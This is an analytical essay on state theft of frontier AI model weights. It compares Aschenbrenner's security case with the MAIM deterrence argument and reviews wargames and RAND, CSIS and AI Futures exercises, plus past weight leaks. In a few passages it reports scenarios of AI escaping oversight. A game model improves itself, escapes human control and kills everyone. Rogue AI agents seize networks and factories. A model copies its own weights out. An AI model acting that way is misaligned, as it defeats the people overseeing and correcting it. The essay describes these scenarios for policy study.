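*Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 forum post, agrees with Aschenbrenner that AI companies are far from being able to stop theft by a state. But it expects that reaching that level of security would slow safety research a lot, which weakens one of the main reasons for protecting the lead. If isolation halved the speed of safety research, a 12-month lead would allow only as much research as six months at the normal speed.

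Aschenbrenner thought the government would insist on strict security sooner or later, perhaps when superintelligence was already close, and that imposing it suddenly would slow research far more than building up to it. That is a good reason to start tightening security early, but it doesn't show how large the slowdown would be, which Anthropic has only begun to measure with its isolated prototype.

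Other critics doubt that a theft would matter as much as Aschenbrenner thinks. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a temporary lead brings little reward, because weapons technology spread quickly between countries even before the digital era and digital technology is easier still to copy. Aschenbrenner would answer that AI able to automate research is different, because a few months' lead could become a decisive one. Delaney's December 2025 review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that China may have too little computing power to compete even with the same models, in which case a theft would not wipe out America's lead.

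Hendrycks and his co-authors make what I would rank as the most serious objection, which applies even if Aschenbrenner's security works perfectly.

A project that no rival could see into or steal from would look to China like a bid for permanent dominance, and China would have strong reason to stop it before it succeeded.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument more on the gap in AI capability between countries than on any particular level of AI. A state with sole control of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, might be able to overpower even rivals with nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the AI, those rivals would also be in danger. Because neither outcome is acceptable to the rivals, they would try to disable the project first. The leading state can foresee this, so it has a reason not to seek dominance.

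Superintelligence Strategy calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks range from covert interference with a training run, through open cyberattacks, to strikes on data centres. The paper predicts that states will behave this way by default, and proposes that governments make the standoff safer by talking to each other, agreeing on limits and putting data centres far from cities.

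MAIM relies on the threat to stop a project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody could prove who was responsible. But a government whose data centre has just failed would still want to know whom to blame, and blaming the wrong state could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

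The clearest trigger for sabotage would be fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an "intelligence recursion". They expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to act. Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that this dynamic delays AI by at least six months. He gets this figure by multiplying three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then resort to sabotage, and a 60% chance that America would back down.

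### Spying and stealing as part of the balance

MAIM depends on espionage, because a government can't decide whether to sabotage a project without knowing how far along it is. Superintelligence Strategy classes weight theft as covert sabotage, a step above ordinary espionage. That label makes sense, even though copying a file breaks nothing, if the danger is one country's lead over others, because theft also narrows that lead. A commenter defending the theory called stealing weights "arguably a type of maiming attack".

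Sabotage, however, narrows the gap by holding back the leader, which delays the most dangerous AI, while theft gives the follower a model that only the leader had. Hendrycks and colleagues also hope MAIM will reduce the risk of someone losing control of a superhuman AI. Theft does not reduce that risk, and could increase it if the thief is in a hurry and understands the model less well than its developer.

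Hendrycks and Khoja nevertheless see a danger in making theft impossible. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Aschenbrenner fears that a successful theft would set off a reckless race. They could both be right, because China has the companies and data centres to race with a stolen model, while Russia would struggle to use one but could still start a war.

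### Keeping out terrorists but not superpowers

Hendrycks and colleagues still want the weights guarded. Their separate nonproliferation policy aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. They consider it "implausible" that companies could protect their weights from a superpower, so they want security good enough to stop terrorists and insiders.

The distinction rests on how each thief would behave. Threats can restrain a superpower, which has cities and an economy to lose, but they have little effect on a terrorist who expects to die. The two also want different things from a model. Hendrycks told Lawfare that rogue actors are a danger because AI could help them with biological weapons, but that a superpower has less interest in such help because it has other means of mass destruction.

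On RAND's scale, the policy would fit around SL3. Delaney concludes that people who favour MAIM should not pursue SL5. Without SL5, rival governments could see more of each other's projects and stop one with a cyberattack instead of a missile.

In practice it may be hard to stop one kind of thief without stopping the other. Aschenbrenner worried about North Korea and Iran, which are states but not superpowers. Stolen weights are also only as secure as the thief's computers, so a terrorist group that couldn't break into an American company might get them from a careless Chinese one.

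### If China can steal the model, why sabotage it?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that easy theft undermines the case for MAIM. If China can steal whatever America builds, America will never have superintelligence to itself, and China has no need to risk a war by attacking data centres. They thought China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, and estimated that China was only about six months behind.

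Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of months could become enormous once AI does the research, as OpenBrain's two-month lead does in *AI 2027*. This is a good answer if thefts are rare or the stolen model takes a long time to get running, but the objection would stand if China could copy every new model within days.

Arnold's objection is harder to answer. He points out that spying to monitor a rival differs little from stealing secrets to get ahead of it. A company that finds an intruder in its systems may not know which the intruder came to do, so it has to assume theft and shut everyone out. Rivals then lose the ability to monitor the project, which MAIM relies on.

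Arnold's broader argument was that states can't reliably observe each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. China will spy on American companies either way, but under MAIM governments would also hold back from hardening their projects, so its defenders have to explain why a country should tolerate a spy who might steal the weights. Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is to replace some of the spying with inspections and checks on where AI chips are, though they say work on these is at an early stage.

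Researchers at RAND would rather make AI projects hard to disable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr would disperse and conceal parts of the industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each side's secrecy would hinder the other's intelligence services.

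### The assumption behind each conclusion

| | *Situational Awareness* | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a Chinese theft | Ends America's lead and its spare time for safety | Narrows a gap that could provoke an attack |
| Security against China | As strong as possible, with government help | Implausible, and provocative if taken too far |
| Security against terrorists | Comes with security against China | Essential |
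| What has to be true | America can shut out a top-priority state operation before AI automates research | Superpowers can keep getting into each other's projects, even against resistance |

Both essays cite RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, whose doubts about reaching SL5 support the position of Hendrycks and colleagues for now. Nevo later estimated that a government programme would need two to three years to reach it, which lends some support to Aschenbrenner's case, but that may be too late. If AI automates research in 2027, America will have to choose, as Aschenbrenner warned, between pressing ahead with weights that China can steal and risking its lead by waiting for better security.

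The same programme would be a problem for MAIM if it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja expect hardening to be slow and to make a country much less competitive, and they want MAIM to last only until states can agree on something more stable. They would also conclude that a rival that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate had hostile intentions. Beijing could easily see Aschenbrenner's isolated, heavily guarded data centres as evidence of such intentions.

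A country could try to satisfy both essays by making its weights hard to copy while leaving its data centres open to attack. For example, an upload limit would stop a thief without protecting the data centre from missiles. But a spy can often use the access needed to copy a model to sabotage it quietly, so closing off that access leaves a rival with the more violent options. In *AI 2027*, failed cyberattacks on China's sealed data centres are followed by plans for military strikes.

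## Intelligence Rising: theft in 43 played games

Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and their critics all make claims about what a rival government would do. In the game Intelligence Rising, players play that government and decide what it does. In a published study of 43 sessions, three of the game's designers report that the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events.

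The game began with a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017 that "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, a project page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Shahar Avin developed the idea at CSER. For two years the game had almost no rules. A design workshop in 2019 added teams, scores and dice, and an online version followed in 2020. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now runs the game.

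### How the game works

Two of the four teams play the US and Chinese governments. The other two play technology companies, usually Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. A session lasts about four hours, and each turn stands for two years.

In every turn, the teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's. Each team gets two policy actions, which can be anything the players can describe, such as a new law or a naval blockade. It also divides its AI researchers among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries lead to others. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

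Each team has scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players, gives two ways to win. A team can develop transformative AI safely, or push one of its scores three points above the next highest and hold it there for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if any team develops transformative AI without enough safety research.

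### One theft, from decision to result

Suppose the Chinese government's players believe that Alphabet is close to transformative AI. They agree with Tencent's players to break into Alphabet's systems and copy its research, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues give as an example of a typical move. The attempt would go roughly like this:

1. The Chinese team spends one of its two actions on the theft and keeps it secret. Its other action has to be public, because the briefing requires at least one public action per turn.
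2. All the teams submit their moves at the same time. Alphabet is protected only if it has already built up its cyber power or happens to choose a defensive action in the same turn.
3. The facilitator weighs up the plan and the two sides' cyber power, then rolls dice.
4. The facilitator tells the Chinese players the result in private and decides what Alphabet's players find out.
5. If the theft succeeds, China and Tencent catch up with some or all of Alphabet's research.

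A five or six on a six-sided die counts as a success, but the briefing does not specify how many dice to roll. Suppose, for illustration, that the facilitator rolls one die for each point of cyber power, and the theft succeeds if the attacker gets more successes than the defender. With five points against Alphabet's two, China would succeed about 65% of the time. If the American government added three points to Alphabet's defence, China's chance would fall to about 37%. Over three attempts against that stronger defence, China would still have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

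Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat the research secrets that players steal as the game's equivalent of model weights, though the two differ a great deal in practice. The game has no weight file that takes time to copy, so an upload limit would do nothing. The usual version also combines researchers, data and computing power in a single research score, so unless the facilitator brings it up, a team can't end up like DeepCent, with a stolen model but too few good chips to run it.

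### How the facilitators studied their own games

Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of them and led the work of collecting what the other three had learned.

After each game the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events, but the team has forms for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder, and each then listed answers to three questions, including one about recurring storylines, strategies and player behaviour. The three facilitators then met, grouped their answers and discussed them.

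The three facilitators' accounts were not independent, even though each person sensibly wrote a list alone before the meeting so that the first speaker wouldn't set the agenda. The facilitators had designed the game together and exchanged lessons throughout the four years, as they acknowledge. For most of the games they also had no form to check their memories against, and people tend to remember a dramatic theft on the last turn better than a quiet game without one.

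The study's central statement about theft is that stealing weights or secrets was "one of the most common things seen in all games", but it gives no count. The statement could mean that a theft happened in every game, or only that thefts were common across the whole set. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also don't report how many attempts failed, so readers can't work out a success rate. A partial count may be possible, since facilitators were asked on a form to rank how prominent eleven themes had been, including espionage and cyber operations.

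### Theft on the final turn

In the early turns, players use cyber power to steal intellectual property and sabotage research. Governments do this more often than companies. In one of the study's examples, the American government and Microsoft attack a secret Tencent project to build transformative AI. Some players prefer older methods, such as bribing a rival's employees.

Theft matters most late in the game, when one bloc (a government and its allied companies) often leads in cyber power and the other in AI research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this split "surprisingly common". The bloc with more cyber power then steals the other's research, sometimes even when the victims have pooled their defences.

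The study doesn't explain why the lead splits this way, but the rules suggest a reason. Researchers working on the next big discovery can't build hacking tools in the same turn, so a team that concentrates on one can easily fall behind in the other. The bloc losing the research race also has more to gain from theft. In another example, China nationalizes Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power.

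A theft on the final turn changes the race at once and leaves the victim no time to rebuild its lead. The study describes several results:

- The blocs attack each other with cyber or military power.
- They start negotiating. Hurried talks at the end of a game usually fail to produce terms that both governments accept, and when they do produce an agreement, someone often breaks it.
- Nobody reacts, and both blocs deploy transformative AI.

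The last of these is dangerous even though nobody fights. Each bloc rolls separately to determine whether its AI is safe, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each AI had a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that both were safe would be 49%. The thief's odds might well be worse than the victim's, because a team that has just stolen its AI has had no time to adapt safety research to it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list lack of time for this work as one reason some teams reach the end poorly prepared.

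In *AI 2027*, the theft happens early enough that a committee can debate a pause eight months later. Players of Intelligence Rising rarely have that long and don't seem to want more time. In almost every game, the facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

The games also differ from *AI 2027* on detection. Players who had done well for hours were often "blindsided" near the end because they had failed to secure their research. This is closer to the hidden theft of Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario than to the February alarm at OpenBrain. The facilitators also found that building up cyber power was sometimes more destabilizing than building up military forces, perhaps because a team can do it in private, while everyone can see an army grow. Many players also seemed to feel that a cyberattack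 broke fewer norms than a military one.

### Do the rules encourage theft?

The game's design probably causes some of this theft. A player who sees a cyber power score on the team's sheet will look for a way to use it. Raising the score is also a way to win, so teams have a reason to do it even if they don't plan to steal anything. By the late game they may have a lot of cyber power and an obvious target.

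A theft takes one action, and the players live with the consequences only briefly. Players who know that a session lasts four hours can tell roughly when the last turn is coming. Retaliation then has little time to hurt, so betrayal is more attractive than it would be for a government that expects to deal with the same rival for decades. Aschenbrenner might reply that superintelligence would be a last turn, because whoever had it first could settle the contest. A government that believed this would have incentives much more like those in the game.

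The earlier version of the game had no cyber power score, so it offers a partial check on whether the score prompted players to steal. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes lessons from more than 30 events, most of them free-form. Players could do whatever they liked, and espionage was one of the ways they tried to get other people's information, even without a score to prompt them. But espionage was only one of 21 topics that had come up at least once, and the paper doesn't report how often it did, so the score could still have turned an occasional move into a routine one.

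Avin and colleagues also encouraged some unlikely moves, suggesting as a rule of thumb that one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This is a good way to discover possibilities that a cautious group would miss, but it makes how often something happens in the games a poor guide to how likely it is.

### Who the players were

Most of the players already knew a good deal about AI. In at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to do so, and 14 more games included at least a couple of people from one of these groups. Five games took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism movement. Many of its members worry about AI risk, and some work on it full time.

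Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this knowledge made the players' actions more realistic. That is probably right for technical matters, since someone who has never heard of model weights is unlikely to think of stealing them. But these players may have read the same warnings about theft as the people who write scenarios. The study cites *Situational Awareness* and RAND's 2024 report on securing weights. A theft in one of these games is therefore not fully independent support for the theft in *AI 2027*.

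The players also knew more about AI companies than about governments. The list of clients has categories for AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups, but none for governments, although three games come under "other". Twenty-one games took place in Britain and seven in the United States. None took place in China, so the people deciding whether China would steal were mostly Europeans and Americans guessing at its leaders' aims.

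### What the games say about states

Some evidence suggests that role-play helps people predict what others will do. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices predicted decisions poorly when the researchers asked them to imagine themselves in someone else's position. When people took on the roles and interacted with each other, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often.

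This research is a good reason to take the players' choices seriously. Players who understand AI and have been told to pursue a government's or company's goals often try to steal a rival's research and often neglect to protect their own. It would be surprising if nobody in a real government had the same idea. But the research tested role-play against decisions people had already made, which nobody can yet do for the theft of a transformative AI system.

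The games are much less useful for judging whether a theft would work, because the facilitator and the dice decide that. In the worked example, the persistent thief's success rate of three in four comes entirely from the dice rule.

The game also can't answer questions about timing. Each turn covers two years, which is far too coarse to show whether the American government would discover a theft within a month. The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly so that the political situation would stay familiar to the players. They later found the faster pace surprisingly accurate, but this doesn't show when a state would decide to steal.

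A team of two or three players also reaches decisions more easily than a government does, because it has no intelligence agency arguing that the evidence is weak and no lawyers or allies to persuade. Real officials might hesitate for months over a reprisal that the players agree on in ten minutes.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless conclude that failure to secure AI systems is one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. The games make that sequence easier to imagine and give companies good reason to rehearse it, but they can't show that it is likely, because the facilitators' own judgement helped produce each step. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) went too far in reporting that the simulations validated growing alarm about runaway competition, because many of the people who designed, ran and played the game already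 shared that alarm.

A stronger test would change one thing at a time. The Hoover Institution's crisis wargame series was designed as an experiment on how cyber operations affect nuclear stability. The designers of Intelligence Rising could similarly run some sessions without a cyber power score, or with defences strong enough to stop most attacks, and compare the endings. If final-turn crises were just as common without a theft, the theft would matter less than the study suggests.

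### Later sessions

The 43 games do not include sessions with a "policy tree", a set of options for governing AI that the designers introduced in 2023. Those sessions could show whether players steal less when the game offers them more ways to cooperate. The team has also promised results from surveys of players before and after a game, but these cover what people learn from playing and probably won't measure how often they steal.

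The audience has grown. According to Google DeepMind, which has built on the charity's example, more than 250 people from governments, technology companies, think tanks and elsewhere have played. The two organisations have also presented *Science 2030*, which is not closely related to espionage. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* describes it as a role-playing simulation of the next five years of AI in science.

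TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, from August 2025, gives the fullest public account of a single later session. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers met in Paris, and Gruetzemacher moderated. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which Gruetzemacher told the players had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. When no team put any resources into safety research, he warned that a catastrophe was only a matter of time. In the game, one team deployed a powerful model in 2027 without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone.

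TIME's article on the Paris game mentions no theft. One may have happened, since players can act in secret and a magazine article leaves a lot out. As far as the article shows, stolen weights played no part in the teams' race to disaster. Each team distrusted the others and wanted to be first.

The article also shows how much a moderator can shape a session. Gruetzemacher told the players what their choices would lead to while they still had choices to make. This suited his purpose of giving them "a more visceral sense" of how fast things could go wrong. TIME noted that the game's rules assume powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. It also noted that the game's creators readily admit the game is a flawed way to predict the future.

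Serving officials have played out the same rivalry. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he started a planning process in 2022 to prepare for AGI. Officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies met in the White House Situation Room and simulated competition between the United States and China under different conditions. Their choices would be better evidence than those of students or AI researchers about how a government might respond to a theft, but the details are classified.

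## Exercises by RAND, the AI Futures Project and CSIS

The White House simulations are classified, but RAND publishes the results of similar exercises. Officials and analysts play the President's top security advisers, and RAND records what they recommend. Nobody plays China in these exercises, whereas a person does in the AI Futures Project's exercise and an AI agent does in a game run by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

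The designers of an exercise can script a theft, so that players begin the session knowing that China has the model, or they can leave it to a player to choose. A player's decision to steal the model is some evidence of what people in that position would try, whereas a scripted theft reflects only what the designers wanted to discuss. The players' reactions to a scripted theft may still be informative.

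### Two hours in the Situation Room

Each exercise in RAND's "Day After AGI" series lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players. They usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players need no preparation and don't have to imitate the officials whose roles they play.

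In the first turn, an expert briefs the participants on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like today's. They discuss courses of action prepared by a fictional staff and recommend one to the President. In the second turn, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and they advise again. Some sessions end with a discussion of what the government could have done beforehand.

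The designers write both turns in advance, so the players' advice doesn't change what happens next. A group that recommends a blockade gets much the same second briefing as one that recommends a summit. The format therefore needs no dice or rulings on whether a plan worked. China can also steal a model only if the designers write the theft into the scenario. The only theft RAND's players can choose is one by the United States.

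Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Notetakers record which questions the players struggled with, and which capabilities and plans they wished they had. By Girven's count, the team ran 52 sessions of nine scenarios in its first year or so, with more than 1,400 player hours. That is 13 or 14 players per session, each of whom could speak for about nine minutes if the briefings took no time. The sessions are a good way to find out what experienced people think of first, but they don't reliably show what those people would decide after a week of argument between agencies.

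### Who did it?

RAND's most informative exercise on attribution does not involve theft. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four sessions held over two months from spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. The players have to advise the President without knowing who is responsible. A week later in game time, they learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own, with unknown goals, that have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking control of factories.

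In all four sessions the players discussed who was behind the attack, and their advice depended on the answer:

| Suspect | What players favoured | China's place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and pre-empting Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Locking down networks before it spreads further | Partner needed at once |

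A government can't easily mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time. The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attackers might have got into. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up well before any crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI.

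The designers prompted some of this by withholding the culprit's identity and asking the players to consider it, so it is unsurprising that every group did. The players had to work out for themselves that the best responses were incompatible with each other, which makes that result more informative.

The same difficulty could arise after a theft. Suppose OpenBrain discovers that its best model has been copied outside the company. If China took it, the President may want to retaliate, as in *AI 2027*. If the model copied itself out, as Nova does in the Centre for Future Generations' "Diplomacy" scenario, the President may need Beijing's help to find the copies and shut them down. Retaliating against China for something an AI did would forfeit that help when it was most useful.

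*AI 2027* skips the stage where RAND's players got stuck. The players had to wait only a week for the answer because it was scripted, but real investigations can take far longer. Officials would probably be under less pressure after a theft than after an attack that killed 26 people, so they could wait for better evidence, but the thief would be using the model in the meantime.

The players also noticed how much they would depend on private companies. Most people who understand advanced AI work for them, and the owners of the affected networks hold the information about what the AI did there. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, likewise recommend that the government expand its pool of AI expertise. The dependence would be even greater after a theft of weights, since most of the evidence would be on the victim's servers and the victim might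 prefer to keep quiet.

Of the 50 players in the four sessions, 17 were current or former officials, 11 of whom made up the entire fourth group. The first three groups had six officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Smith and colleagues sometimes report that a point came up in two of the four sessions without saying which two, so it is hard to tell whether officials reacted differently from analysts. They suggest running the scenario again with the ability to attribute the attack quickly. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the disagreement better attribution could remove.

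### Crises without a stolen model

*Two Moonshots* is the RAND exercise closest to the race in *AI 2027*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks the government for support because it has crossed what it considers the threshold for AGI.

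RAND mentions no theft by either side in its summary of the results. Espionage has a minor role. American spies presumably uncovered the Chinese programme, and the players wanted the government to follow AI progress abroad more closely.

The players disagreed about how much being first would matter. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Countering China's work might mean sabotage, theft or tighter export controls. Players who put safety first would have given up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

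OpenBrain's oversight committee argues over much the same positions in *AI 2027*, and in this exercise a large Chinese budget is enough to produce them. But Predd and colleagues wrote the Chinese programme into the briefing, so the exercise can't show that China would start one.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another exercise, run in ten sessions with 119 participants. In the briefing, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups try to get similar weapons. The players asked for more counterintelligence and closer monitoring of who was acquiring what. They were divided on whether to restrict AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. Guarding weights is a way of restricting models, and it loses much of its value if several groups can already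 get an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

RAND's European branch worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, to build that problem into an exercise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes the exercise, in which 15 to 20 senior officials play cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards appears, and the government loses the leverage it had in the first turn.

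For a minister trying to stop criminals, a foreign company publishing a model is worse than a Chinese theft, because China would probably keep a stolen model to itself. Publication is also less likely to start a conflict between states, because a government may resent the company but has no break-in to retaliate for.

Most of the other published sessions are about different subjects. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about economic and social disruption, in which players warned that AI could displace workers faster than safety nets could cope. Adding *Robot Insurgency*, *Two Moonshots* and *Viral Uplift* brings the total to 46 sessions, and none of their scenarios starts with the theft of an American model. RAND chose the subjects, so this count isn't evidence that a theft is unlikely.

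### When America is the one behind

In *Cyber Surprise*, a RAND exercise from March 2026, China has the stronger AI for cyberattacks. The American players reportedly favoured acquiring or disrupting it.

"Acquiring" could mean several things. In *Robot Insurgency*, players wanted to capture copies of the rogue AI and study them, which is close to ordinary security work when the copies are already in your own networks. Breaking into a Chinese data centre to copy a model's weights would be theft, like China's theft from OpenBrain.

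If the players had the second in mind, their preference suggests that a government that is behind will want to steal, which fits the theft stories and the pattern in Intelligence Rising. But it also suggests that the wish to steal has little to do with whether that government is China's. The thief in most written scenarios is Chinese because their writers expect America to be ahead.

RAND's players work from courses of action that the designers have drafted for the fictional staff. If stealing the Chinese model was on that list, the players approved someone else's idea, and their recommendation is weaker evidence than if they had come up with it themselves. The recommendation was also easy to make, since the exercise ends before anyone has to carry out the theft and nobody plays the Chinese official who discovers it.

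The two options also conflict. Sabotage is likely to alert the Chinese and end whatever access the Americans have, while copying a model works best if the owner suspects nothing. A government that wanted both would have to steal first, and the Chinese system would stay dangerous until the theft was complete. Hendrycks and his co-authors class theft as a form of sabotage, but the two are quite different for people who have to choose between them in a crisis.

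### The AI Futures Project's exercise

Players in the AI Futures Project's exercise take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems. When someone plays China, that player can decide whether to steal model weights.

Whether the theft is a turning point depends on where the session starts. If play began in January 2027 on the story's calendar, the person playing China could decide whether to steal Agent-2, but if it began in March, they would already have a stolen copy. Someone who heard afterwards only that China had the weights couldn't tell whether a player had chosen to steal them.

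The outcome also depends on who plays China. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Kwa, who works on measuring AI abilities, have both written about taking part. One of Kwa's two sessions had a cautious and capable China. Such a government might decide theft wasn't worth the risk, or might steal without the White House finding out. Either would remove the February alarm that much of *AI 2027* depends on. A few players' accounts can't show how often people choose either course.

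The exercises informed *AI 2027*, and players now may have read it and know that China steals the model. Thefts in sessions held before its publication in April 2025 are therefore better evidence than thefts in later sessions, although the same group ran both.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors write in AI 2027 that they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and they planned to give prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but they made every decision for both the US and Chinese governments. An exercise improves on this because the person playing China can do something the designers didn't expect.

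### CSIS and the members of Congress

In July 2026, members of Congress played *Red Kraken*, a CSIS game about a conflict over Taiwan in which an AI agent plays China. The designers set ten "attack surfaces", the parts of the American system that the agent can attack. The agent concentrated on the private logistics companies that the military relies on. In the third move, while the Americans were still trying to defend a broad range of targets, it attacked the undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo.

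The agent's targets included the data used to train the software and API keys, the codes that let one program use another's services. A stolen key might let a thief query a model at someone else's expense, and perhaps distil it, but it wouldn't provide the weights. The agent was trying to make American software give wrong answers, and China needs access to the software to do that, but not a copy of it.

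The agent chose these targets itself, but only from the designers' list, so it could steal from an AI company only if the list included one. An advantage of using an AI player is that the designers could run the same game hundreds of times and count what it does. But the counts would describe the agent's habits, which may differ from the Chinese government's.

Representative Michael McCaul came closer to mentioning model theft when he spoke of the destruction that Anthropic's Mythos model could cause "in the wrong hands" (Defense One, 2026). He estimated that China was three to five months behind. If he is right, China will soon have a comparable model, and stealing Mythos would save it only those months. That time would matter a great deal if AI were speeding up research as in *AI 2027*, and much less otherwise. Criminals and smaller states, which can't build such a model, would gain more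 from a theft.

### Scripted and chosen events

| Exercise | What the designers fix | What the players choose | Theft of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | The attack and the culprit | Whom to suspect, how America responds | None |
| Two Moonshots | China's programme, the American company's claim | How America responds | None in RAND's summary |
| Viral Uplift | The pandemic, the race for similar weapons | How America responds | None in RAND's summary |
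| European exercises | The misused model, the open-weight competitor | How the cabinet responds | None; the competitor's weights are open |
| Cyber Surprise | China's stronger cyber AI | How America responds | Players reportedly favoured acquiring or disrupting China's AI |
| AI Futures Project | The starting situation | What governments, companies and AIs do | Open to China's player |
| CSIS | Ten attack surfaces | What to attack and defend | The agent went after AI software and its data |

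People who hear about an exercise second-hand can easily miss this distinction. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticized AI companies for rehearsing "the day after" a major cyberattack, a practice Axios had reported that October. He argued that debates about cybersecurity have followed the same script for thirty years, and that the news media treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because such serious people are worried about it. Lawson was criticizing the companies' planning, and Girven says clearly that RAND isn't making predictions. But a newspaper could truthfully report that former cabinet officials had spent an afternoon dealing with a Chinese theft, and many readers would conclude that the officials expected one.

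An exercise with a scripted theft can still be useful. If a dozen former officials are told in the game that China has copied the best American model, and they can't agree in two hours on what to tell the President, the government has found a gap in its plans. It can fix this without knowing how likely the theft is.

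## What has been stolen or leaked so far, and what it says about the odds

As of early December 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a closed frontier model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights to itself. The known incidents are leaks of weights by people who already had them, thefts of other secrets, several accidents and a great deal of distillation.

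### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. Eight days later the weights were on the message board 4chan, according to the background notes to Manifold's forecasting question *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?*, which is about a biology model that Google released on similar terms. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. A good home connection can download that in a few hours.

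At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu", and people who tried it noticed that it answered much like models from the French AI company Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

Both leaks came to light almost at once because the leakers published the files, which a spy would not do. Both developers had also given the weights to outsiders, which OpenBrain never does with Agent-2. Intruders have taken closed weights from at least one small company, NovelAI, whose image-generating models circulated online after an October 2022 break-in. No leading developer has reported a similar theft.

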